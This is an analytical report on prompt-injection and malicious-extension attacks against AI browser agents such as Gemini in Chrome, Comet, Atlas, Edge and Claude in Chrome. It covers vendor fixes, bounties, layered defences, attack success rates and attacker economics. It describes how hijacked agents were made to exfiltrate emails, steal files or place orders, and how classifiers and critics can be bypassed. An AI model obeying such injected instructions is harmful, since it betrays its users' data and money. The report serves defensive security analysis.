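On 23 October 2025, Unit 42, the research team at Palo Alto Networks, told Google about a more conventional flaw in Chrome's Gemini panel. A malicious extension that the user had already installed could exploit it using a permission common among ad blockers. The user only had to open Gemini for the extension to run its own code inside the panel. It could then take screenshots, read local files, and turn on the camera and microphone without asking.

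Extensions are allowed to change web pages, including the Gemini website in an ordinary tab. But Chrome gives the same website extra powers when it loads in the panel, and extensions are not supposed to control parts of the browser itself. Google had failed to enforce that boundary in the panel. Google did not dispute the vulnerability. It reproduced the flaw, assigned it CVE-2026-0628 and released a fix in early January, about ten weeks after the report. SecurityWeek lists the fixed versions, starting with Chrome 143.0.7499.192.

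In September 2026, Gal Weizman of Forever Security described similar attacks, under the name BragJack, on Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon and Claude in Chrome. The Chrome attack uses the same flaw as Unit 42's, so it should not count as new. Xakep's *Вредоносное расширение может перехватить контроль над ИИ-помощниками в Chromium-браузерах* (2026) explains the shared weakness. Each browser gives its agent considerable powers but accepts commands only from a page the vendor controls, and Weizman's extension could insert its own code into that page.

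Comet trusted several of Perplexity's domains, including a testing domain with weaker protection than the main site. The extension used that domain to give the agent orders. According to Clubic's *Des chercheurs ont réussi à détourner les fonctions IA de Chrome, Edge*, the agent then read the five latest emails in the test account, summarised them and sent the summary to another address. In Edge, Weizman exploited a brief moment when the assistant switched between two modes.

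Weizman calls this "prompt forcing". Unlike in an indirect prompt injection, the attacker's instructions reach the agent as the request itself, so a classifier that scans web pages has nothing to detect. An alignment critic may not help either, because the request it checks against came from the attacker.

These attacks require an installed extension, which makes them harder to spread than a comment on X. Unit 42 replies that malicious extensions have become more common in official stores, and that criminals have bought or hijacked legitimate ones and sent harmful updates to their existing users. Weizman knew of no real attacks using BragJack.

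Google and Microsoft have patched their browsers. Microsoft released its fix in early July in Edge 150.0.4078.48. Trent (2026), in *Security Check-in Quick Hits*, says the other vendors paid bounties, but it is less clear whether all of them have released fixes. Clubic's *Une simple extension peut détourner votre IA et voler vos données* gives the amounts, which total $20,500.

| Product | Bounty | Access the attacker gained | Public identifier |
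|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini in Chrome | $7,000 | Files, camera, microphone and screenshots | CVE-2026-0628 |
| Comet | $7,000 | Files and full control of the agent | None |
| Edge | $5,000 | Control of the agent and browser | CVE-2026-55945 |
| Opera Neon | $900 | Emails and other data shown by the agent | None |
| Claude in Chrome | $600 | Emails and other data shown by the agent | None |

Clubic attributes the differences to what each attack could reach. That seems plausible, because an extension with permission to change every page can already read the user's webmail. Hijacking Claude therefore gave the extension less new power than access to the camera or local files would have.

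### Which fixes held

The table brings the cases together. "Reported" is the date on which the researchers first told a vendor.

| Case | Entry point | Outcome shown | Reported | Response | Did it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comet, account takeover | Reddit comment | Login code stolen | July 2025 | Fixes of an unknown kind | Not fully |
| Comet, local files | Calendar invitation | File contents stolen | October 2025 | Fixed rule in code | Yes, after a second patch |
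| BioShocking, six products | Puzzle page | Credentials stolen | October 2025 to January 2026 | Fixed in Atlas, failed patch in Claude, none reported elsewhere | No independent check |
| Atlas, WhatsApp | Comment on X | Phishing messages sent | January 2026 | Risk acknowledged, no patch | Product since withdrawn |
| Atlas, Amazon | Comment on X | Unauthorised order | January 2026 | Existing block on the purchase button, no patch | The block held, but Rufus placed the order |
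| Claude in Chrome | Email | Inbox copied, accounts taken over | December 2025 | Report closed | No fix as of August 2026 |
| Gemini panel | Installed extension | Access to files and camera | October 2025 | Code fix | No reported bypass |
| BragJack, Edge | Installed extension | Agent hijacked | Not published | Code fix | No reported bypass |
| BragJack, Comet, Neon and Claude | Installed extension | Emails stolen | Not published | Bounties paid | Unclear |

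Perplexity's rule on local files comes closest to closing a whole class of attack. It applies whether the injection arrives in an invitation, an email or an advert, and whatever language or disguise the attacker uses. The agent can only open files through the browser, so Perplexity can control every route once it has found them all. But the rule covers only one kind of harm, and it may not stop an attacker who bypasses the agent's normal controls. Weizman's extension also reached local files through Comet, but the published accounts don't say whether this was before or after February's patch.

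The block on Atlas's purchase button was also a fixed rule, if Zenity is right, and every attempt to break it failed. It didn't prevent the purchase because OpenAI didn't control every way to place an order. A rule about one button can't cover a shop's own assistant, and shops will presumably add more such routes as they build tools for agents to call directly. OpenAI could have kept the agent off Amazon entirely, which would have been safer, but then the agent couldn't have helped with the shopping.

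Google's fix for the Gemini panel fully closed one attack route, as far as anyone has reported. But it protected only Chrome, and Weizman found similar mistakes in four other products, so each vendor had to fix its own code. OpenAI's fix for BioShocking may have been even narrower, if it only taught the agent to recognise one type of game.

Perplexity took 93 days to produce its first version of the file rule, compared with two days for its first response to Brave. Much of that time passed before any engineering began, since Perplexity didn't acknowledge the problem to Zenity until six weeks after the report.

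### What counts as a vulnerability

Vendors most readily accepted reports as vulnerabilities when an attacker had crossed a boundary in their code. Google and Microsoft treated the extension attacks as ordinary security bugs, with identifiers and version numbers. Vendors were less consistent when an attacker persuaded the agent to misuse its legitimate access. They rated some of these reports critical, only acknowledged others and closed others, even when the harm was similar.

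Anthropic paid Weizman for an attack that requires the victim to install a malicious extension, but closed Zenity's report of an attack that requires only an email and could lead to the loss of several accounts. These decisions look backwards if judged by the danger to users. They make more sense under Anthropic's later bounty policy, which excludes problems with a model's responses. This is only a likely explanation, because Anthropic has not published its reasons in either case.

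Perplexity was inconsistent in a different way. In October 2025 it received reports from LayerX and Zenity within two days of each other, both describing a hijacked agent that gave away credentials. LayerX says Perplexity closed or ignored its report, whereas Perplexity rated Zenity's as critical. Perhaps stealing local files, as in Zenity's attack, seemed worse than stealing data from a website, or perhaps LayerX's attack seemed unlikely because it required playing a game. Zenity's attack also had an obvious fix, since Perplexity could remove the agent's access to files without making it much less useful.

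OpenAI declined Roesner and Kohlbrenner's report because they had not shown a complete injection attack. It accepted the risk after Zenity demonstrated one that ran from a comment on X to messages on WhatsApp, but it still had no specific fix to offer.

There is a reasonable case for treating injections differently from other bugs. Giving every successful injection its own identifier and deadline might leave a vendor with thousands of entries for what is really one unsolved problem, and closing any one of them would make users little safer. Michael Bargury, Zenity's co-founder, partly agrees. He said in Zenity's announcement that PleaseFix "is not a bug" but an inherent vulnerability in such systems. Still, Zenity's own report led to a specific rule in Comet that stopped a specific harm, so there was something to fix even without a bug in the usual sense.

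## Whether layering makes attacks too costly

According to Parker, Chrome combines deterministic and probabilistic defences to make it "difficult and costly" for attackers to cause harm. OpenAI wanted its cycle of finding and fixing attacks on Atlas to "raise the cost of exploitation". Neither company claims that its defences stop every attack. If an attack costs more to prepare than it earns, a criminal who wants money should give up or look for other victims. Neither company has published an estimate of what an attack costs or earns, so anyone testing the claim has to combine figures from other sources.

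Google had already made a narrower version of the claim. Díaz, Kern and Olive (2025) write in *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* that defences based on a model's reasoning significantly increase the difficulty and cost for attackers. In their account, fixed rules instead limit the worst that a compromised agent can do.

### A T-shirt and a malicious review

Parker illustrates Chrome's defences with an agent shopping for T-shirts. Suppose a user asks for a plain navy T-shirt from a shop where she has an account, and a review on the product page contains an injection. The attacker could be a thief who wants the agent to open her webmail and pass on her messages, or a dishonest seller on the same site who only wants the agent to buy his shirt at three times the price.

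Chrome first judges what the model should receive, and code enforces that judgement. In the full design, Chrome leaves out frames from unrelated origins, which would remove a hostile advert. The review comes from the shop's own origin, so either injection gets through.

Spotlighting and training rely on the planning model's own judgement, and will probably stop most attempts by either attacker.

The prompt-injection classifier also checks the page. Its result is a judgement too, but if it flags the review, code blocks the resulting actions. The thief's injection has to direct the agent to her mail, which is odd in a clothing review, but the seller's could pass for an enthusiastic customer's opinion. Chrome's older Safe Browsing scans also run, but they detect traditional scams and would be unlikely to flag a reputable shop.

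If the planner follows the thief's instructions, the alignment critic should veto the visit to the user's webmail, because buying a T-shirt doesn't require it. The seller's shirt is harder to catch, because the user asked for a T-shirt to be put in the basket. Parker doesn't say whether the critic receives the price. Code keeps the critic from seeing the review, but its verdict is still a judgement.

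The thief also needs the gating function to approve a new origin, which is another judgement that code enforces. The seller's attack stays on the shop's site, so it doesn't need that approval. Chrome's check on model-generated URLs is a fixed rule. It would stop a thief who skipped the webmail and tried to send the user's home address to his own server inside a link, but it doesn't affect the seller.

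The last layer is the user's confirmation. Chrome's fixed rules require it before the agent visits a listed sensitive site or uses a stored password, but her webmail may not be on the list, and she is already signed in to the shop. At the payment page, confirmation depends on a model detecting that a purchase is about to happen. Google's illustration shows the agent stopping there and offering the user a "Take over task" button. She can then notice that the basket contains an expensive shirt she didn't want.

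The thief therefore has to get past the planner, the classifier, the critic and the gating function. The seller mainly has to get past the planner and the classifier, and then hope that the user doesn't check her basket. Chrome's fixed rules do little to stop him. Díaz and colleagues give an example of a policy that would hinder him more, by blocking any purchase over $500 and requiring confirmation between $100 and $500. A $90 shirt would still go through without a prompt, but the policy would limit what he could earn from each order.

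### How much each layer adds

If the planner, the classifier and the critic each stopped 90% of attacks, and their failures were independent, one attack in 1,000 would get past all three. Real failures are unlikely to be independent, because an attack that fools the planner is probably better than average. The correct calculation uses conditional pass rates, which count only the attacks that have already beaten the earlier layers:

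P(success) = P(planner obeys) × P(classifier misses, given that the planner obeys) × P(critic approves, given both).

Suppose the planner still stops 90% of attacks, but the classifier misses half of those that remain and the critic approves half of those the classifier misses. The success rate is then 10% × 50% × 50% = 2.5%, which is 25 times the rate calculated by assuming that the layers fail independently.

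Published attack success rates allow a rough estimate of how much a set of safeguards adds. In Anthropic's November 2025 test, attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 8.0% of the time without safeguards and 1.4% with the new ones. The safeguards therefore let through about 18% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. For the three other models, the figure was between 14% and 20%. These figures are approximate because the attacker was adaptive and may have used different attacks in each configuration.

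The same safeguards did much worse when Anthropic tested them against stronger attacks from professional red-teamers. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports that these attacks succeeded 17.6% of the time against Opus 4.5 without safeguards and 16.7% of the time with the strongest safeguards available in November 2025. This means about 95% of the attacks that worked without safeguards still worked with them. Anthropic also changed the model's thinking setting and how it graded results between the two tests, so they aren't exactly comparable, but those changes probably don't explain such a large difference.

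| Test | Without safeguards | With safeguards | Share let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, November 2025 attacks and safeguards | 8.0% | 1.4% | 18% |
| Opus 4.5, stronger attacks, November 2025 safeguards | 17.6% | 16.7% | 95% |
| Opus 4.6, computer use, after 200 attempts | 78.6% | 57.1% | 73% |
| Opus 5, stronger attacks, newest safeguards | 3.8% | 0% | 0% |

The Opus 4.6 row uses figures that VentureBeat reported. An attack counts as successful in that row if any of 200 attempts worked, which gives the attacker many chances to find a gap in the safeguards.

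A conditional pass rate thus measures a layer against a particular set of attacks, and vendors can't assume it will stay the same. The November safeguards looked strong until better attacks arrived. The newest safeguards, which add a classifier much like Chrome's critic, stopped every attack on Sonnet 5, Opus 5 and Mythos 5. Against Fable 5, 0.3% of attacks succeeded, all in what Anthropic calls low-severity scenarios. But Anthropic trains its safeguards on a growing library of known attacks and doesn't say how much that library overlaps with the test.

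### When layers fail together

Different language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of exam questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, whereas random choices would have matched a third of the time. Models from the same company shared wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a similar pattern in 568 forecasting questions. The errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 (1 is perfect), although the models may have seen some of the answers in training.

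Neither study tested attacks, but Kim and colleagues also asked models to judge other models' answers, which resembles the alignment critic's job. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially ones from their own company, because they accepted wrong answers they would also have given. Google built Chrome's critic with Gemini, which also does the planning, and a variant of the critic judges new origins. These three layers may therefore share many weaknesses.

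Giving each layer different information should help. Chrome does this by keeping page text away from the critic. Giving a model a different task helps too. In Chen, Zhang and colleagues' tests, models had flagged 74% of the pages whose injections they followed, so a second copy of the same model, used only as a detector, would have missed just over a quarter of the successful attacks. The two copies' failures would be far from independent, but the detector would still be a useful layer.

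Attackers can also reuse an idea against several models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public contest in which 464 people attacked 13 models from nine companies. Some strategies worked against several model families and in 21 of the 41 scenarios. Contestants could adapt an attack that worked on one model for use on another, so the results may exaggerate how well attacks transfer. Some attacks did not transfer at all, and the researchers published 95 that had beaten Alibaba's Qwen but none of the closed models.

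One layer can even weaken another. In Anthropic's coding tests, for example, a classifier for risky cybersecurity requests passed many of them to an older model that was easier to hijack. Because of this risk, *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim et al., 2026) recommends designing all the defences together.

### When an attack pays

A simple model, which is this reference's own and not a vendor's, can show how these layers affect an attacker's profits. An attack pays if

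N × p × V > C.

N is the number of times agents encounter the injection before someone fixes the weakness or removes the page. p is the probability that the injection succeeds in any one encounter. V is the value the attacker can get from a success, given the limits on what the agent can do. C is the cost of finding a working attack and placing it where agents will read it.

Trained planners, classifiers and critics lower p. Fixed rules mainly lower V. For example, hijacking Comet's agent is worth less now that the agent can't open local files. A fast response lowers N. Red-teaming raises C, because an outsider has to search longer once the vendor has found and fixed the easier attacks.

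Suppose an attack costs $5,000 to develop, succeeds in 1.4% of exposures and earns $10 per success. Over 100,000 exposures, the attacker can expect to earn $14,000, a profit of $9,000. If the vendor fixes the weakness after 20,000 exposures, the attacker earns only $2,800 and loses $2,200. The break-even point is about 35,700 exposures, so if agents encountered the injection 1,000 times a day, the vendor would have about five weeks to stop it. Perplexity took 114 days to get from Zenity's first report to a working rule on local files, and a vendor facing a criminal attack would also need time to discover it, since criminals don't report their attacks.

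Because the terms multiply, halving any one of them halves the attacker's return. This is a good reason to combine rules with judgements. A vendor that can't make its classifier more accurate can still add a rule that reduces what a successful attacker can take, and that rule keeps working when the attacker rewrites the injection.

The argument is weaker against targeted attacks. If one executive's account is worth $1 million to an attacker, a single exposure has an expected return of 1.4% × $1,000,000 = $14,000. Fixing the weakness quickly makes little difference, because the attacker needs only one victim and can send another email if the first fails. A payment limit can still protect the executive's money. If the agent can't pay more than $500 without approval, the expected return from one fraudulent payment is at most $7. No similar rule limits the value of a confidential document that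 the agent has permission to read and send.

The table varies the assumptions. The cost is $5,000 except in the last row.

| Case | Exposures | Success per exposure | Value | Expected return | Pays? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many users, slow fix | 100,000 | 1.4% | $10 | $14,000 | Yes |
| Many users, faster fix | 20,000 | 1.4% | $10 | $2,800 | No |
| One valuable target | 1 | 1.4% | $1 million | $14,000 | Yes |
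| Many users, slow fix, stronger defences | 100,000 | 0.08% | $10 | $800 | No |
| One valuable target, stronger defences | 1 | 0.08% | $1 million | $800 | No |
| Many users, faster fix, practised attack | 20,000 | 50% | $10 | $100,000 | Yes |
| Many users, faster fix, $20 attack | 20,000 | 1.4% | $10 | $2,800 | Yes |

At the 0.08% attack success rate Anthropic reports for Opus 4.8 with safeguards, neither the broad attack nor the targeted one would be profitable. But that rate is an average, which is probably the wrong value of p for a careful attacker who can practise in private, discard the attempts that fail and publish only the one that works.

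OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes an injection that outside researchers reported in 2025. In testing, it worked 50% of the time with one user request. A real attacker can't choose the user's words, so the success rate would probably be lower. Still, the calculation shows how much practice can matter, because with p at 50%, even the faster fix comes far too late. The vendor's average rate then mainly affects C, since it determines how long the attacker must search for an injection that works.

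V is the attacker's gain, which may be much smaller than the victim's loss. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026), a study of injected news aimed at AI trading agents, estimates that an attacker could make each agent place about $16,000 of orders but earn only about $10 per agent by trading ahead of them. To earn even that, the attacker would need money and access to a broker. Turning stolen mail or fraudulent orders into cash also takes work, so some attacks that would badly hurt users may not be worth a criminal's time.

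### Willison's objection

Simon Willison, a programmer who has written about prompt injection since 2022, rejects the idea that a low enough failure rate makes these products safe. In *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, Willison (2025) called Anthropic's original rate of 11.2% "a catastrophic failure rate". He had trouble imagining that releasing such agents could be a good idea without completely reliable protection. He also thought it unreasonable to expect ordinary users to make good decisions about the risks.

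Anthropic's reported rates have fallen far since then, but his objection applies to any rate above zero. Vendors might reply that people already accept imperfect protection against fraud. OpenAI compares a browser agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. Some customers will lie to her and succeed. The company limits how much she can refund, so it can stay in business even if she misses some lies.

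The comparison supports fixed limits better than it supports low failure rates. The refund limit caps the company's loss at a roughly known amount, but a user who gives an agent access to her mailbox has no comparable limit. She also bears the loss herself, whereas the company can spread its losses over many customers. A defence that makes attacks unprofitable on average can still leave an individual user with an emptied account.

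Willison's experience with browser agents gives reasons both to use them and to distrust them. In December 2025, he had his first success with one when Claude found a setting in his Cloudflare account in under two minutes. He called the experience very positive but remained "deeply skeptical", and he had watched the agent "like a hawk". Two months later, he used Claude in Chrome again to add labels to a chart. An expert who supervises every step can get real value from the agent at little risk. But many people want an agent they don't have to watch, and a failure rate that Willison can manage by watching may be too high for them.

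### Rules first, or rules alone

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre shares much of Willison's pessimism but reaches a more practical conclusion. In December 2025, David C, its technical director for platforms research, described a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy" in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. A confused deputy is a program that an attacker tricks into misusing its privileges. Programmers can fix this weakness in ordinary software, as they did for databases, but David C argues that nobody can remove it from a language model in the same way. He therefore recommends that developers reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may not be a good use for a language model.

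He wants designs to rely more on deterministic safeguards and less on keeping malicious text away from the model. One simple rule he recommends, which came from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista, is that when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level. A browser agent that had read a stranger's review could do only what the stranger could do, so it couldn't spend the user's money. The rule would stop the dishonest seller, but it would also stop the agent from buying a T-shirt on almost any site with reviews.

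Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is more flexible. It lists three properties of an agent: processing untrustworthy input, having access to private data or sensitive systems, and being able to change things or communicate externally. Until researchers can reliably detect prompt injection, the rule allows an agent no more than two of these in one session unless a person supervises it or there is another reliable check.

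The T-shirt task needs all three, since the agent reads reviews, uses the customer's account and places an order. A developer could remove one by letting the agent read only trusted text, but then it couldn't read the reviews. Running the agent in a browser without the customer's logins would protect her account, but she would have to complete the order herself. The developer could instead require her approval for the purchase, as Chrome tries to do. Meta accepts that users may approve requests blindly, and that supervision is poorly suited to some background tasks. Meta also allows an agent to change configuration during a session. For example, the agent could research products on the open web, then lose the ability to communicate externally before it gets access to private systems.

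Díaz and colleagues oppose relying on rules alone because rules lack context and can "overly restrict utility". Sending an email after reading a document may be what the user asked for or it may be theft, and a simple rule can't distinguish the two. They also oppose relying only on a model's judgement, particularly for critical or irreversible actions. David C recommends combining rules with marking untrusted text and monitoring for attacks, though he warns against products that claim to stop prompt injection entirely and against lists of known bad phrases.

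How much a rule limits an agent's usefulness depends heavily on the rule. Comet can still do nearly everything a user would want after losing access to local files. BrowserOS completed about as many tasks with SOPGuard's labels as without them, although users would face extra prompts. But banning an agent from every site with user-generated content would make it much less useful.

*Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (2026) proposes a compromise in which code outside the model enforces policies that take the task's context into account. In Help Net Security's *Google’s $10,000 refund test shows why AI agents need zero trust*, Shubham Saboo and Eric Dong of Google recommend a similar division, with the model doing the reasoning and the infrastructure enforcing strict limits. Policies that take context into account give the agent more freedom than a static rule would, but if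 a model decides what the context requires, as in Chrome's gating function, the code will also enforce the model's mistakes. A fixed rule, such as a spending limit, doesn't have this problem, so it is a better choice wherever a developer can express the danger as a number or a list.

### Cheap attempts and cheaper attackers

A single attempt at an attack takes little money or effort, which undercuts the cost argument's assumption that finding a successful attack is expensive. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a benchmark in which one strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time. The success rate rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with 100.

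Dziemian and colleagues' contest gives a rough idea of C. Contestants made about 272,000 attempts and succeeded 8,648 times, or about once in 31 attempts. The prize pool was $40,000, or less than $5 per success. That figure leaves out most of the value of the contestants' time, and many successes probably relied on similar ideas. The contest was also easier than a real attack in some ways, since contestants could read the conversation before the injection and knew exactly which action they had to cause. But most successes also had to leave no trace in the agent's final answer.

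Hardening a model raises the cost of a successful attack, but that cost is still small. Attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.5% of the time against Opus 4.5, so an attacker would need about 12 attempts per success against Gemini and 200 against Opus. *Agent Against Agent* (2026) estimates that 10,000 queries to an agent running a model such as GPT-5 can cost more than $100, or a little over a cent each. At that price, 200 automated attempts would cost a few dollars.

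Contestants also showed no sign of running out of attacks. For every model, the number of successes rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. This suggests that fixing a few hundred attacks may leave many more to find. It doesn't show that red-teaming is futile, because a vendor that fixed weaknesses during the contest might have slowed the contestants down. Charlie Eriksen, a security researcher at Aikido Security, made a similar criticism of OpenAI's programme. He told Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*, that red-teaming can catch obvious failures but doesn't "change the underlying dynamic".

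AI is making the search for attacks even cheaper. *Agent Against Agent* describes PIMiner, an automated system that builds up a library of attack strategies. Training it cost about $20 in model access fees, on top of a Claude Code subscription that covered the attacking model. Without the subscription, that model would have added about $115. Reinforcement learning, the method OpenAI used for its attacker, typically costs more, and the attacks it produces often transfer poorly to other models.

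If C is $20 instead of $5,000, the broad attack in the example breaks even after about 143 exposures. The change matters even more for targeted attacks. At a success rate of 1.4%, a single target has to be worth about $357,000 to justify spending $5,000, but only about $1,430 to justify spending $20. Attacks that made sense only against executives could then make sense against ordinary people with savings.

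Vendors have two good replies. The first is that cheaper AI also helps their red teams, and OpenAI expects its computing power and its access to the agent's reasoning to keep it ahead of outsiders. The second is that searching for a working attack leaves evidence. David C notes that attackers will probably have to refine an injection before it works, so a vendor that monitors failed tool calls could detect the attack early. Monitoring should work against someone who practises on the vendor's service, but not against someone who develops an attack on an open model and tries it on the real product only a few times.

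The search is also only part of C. The attacker still has to place the injection where enough agents will read it, for example by buying adverts, and then turn what he steals into money without getting caught. AI may not reduce those costs nearly as much. A vendor can raise them by requiring the user to approve any new delivery address or payee, which makes it harder to cash out. This would add one click for an honest user, and it would work however little the attacker had spent on finding his injection.

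Not every attacker is motivated by profit, either. Google's search of the public web found pranks and a few attempts to delete files. Making attacks take more money or effort may deter a prankster, but it won't deter a government or a stalker determined to read one person's messages. A user's best protection against them is to keep the agent signed out of the account that holds those messages.
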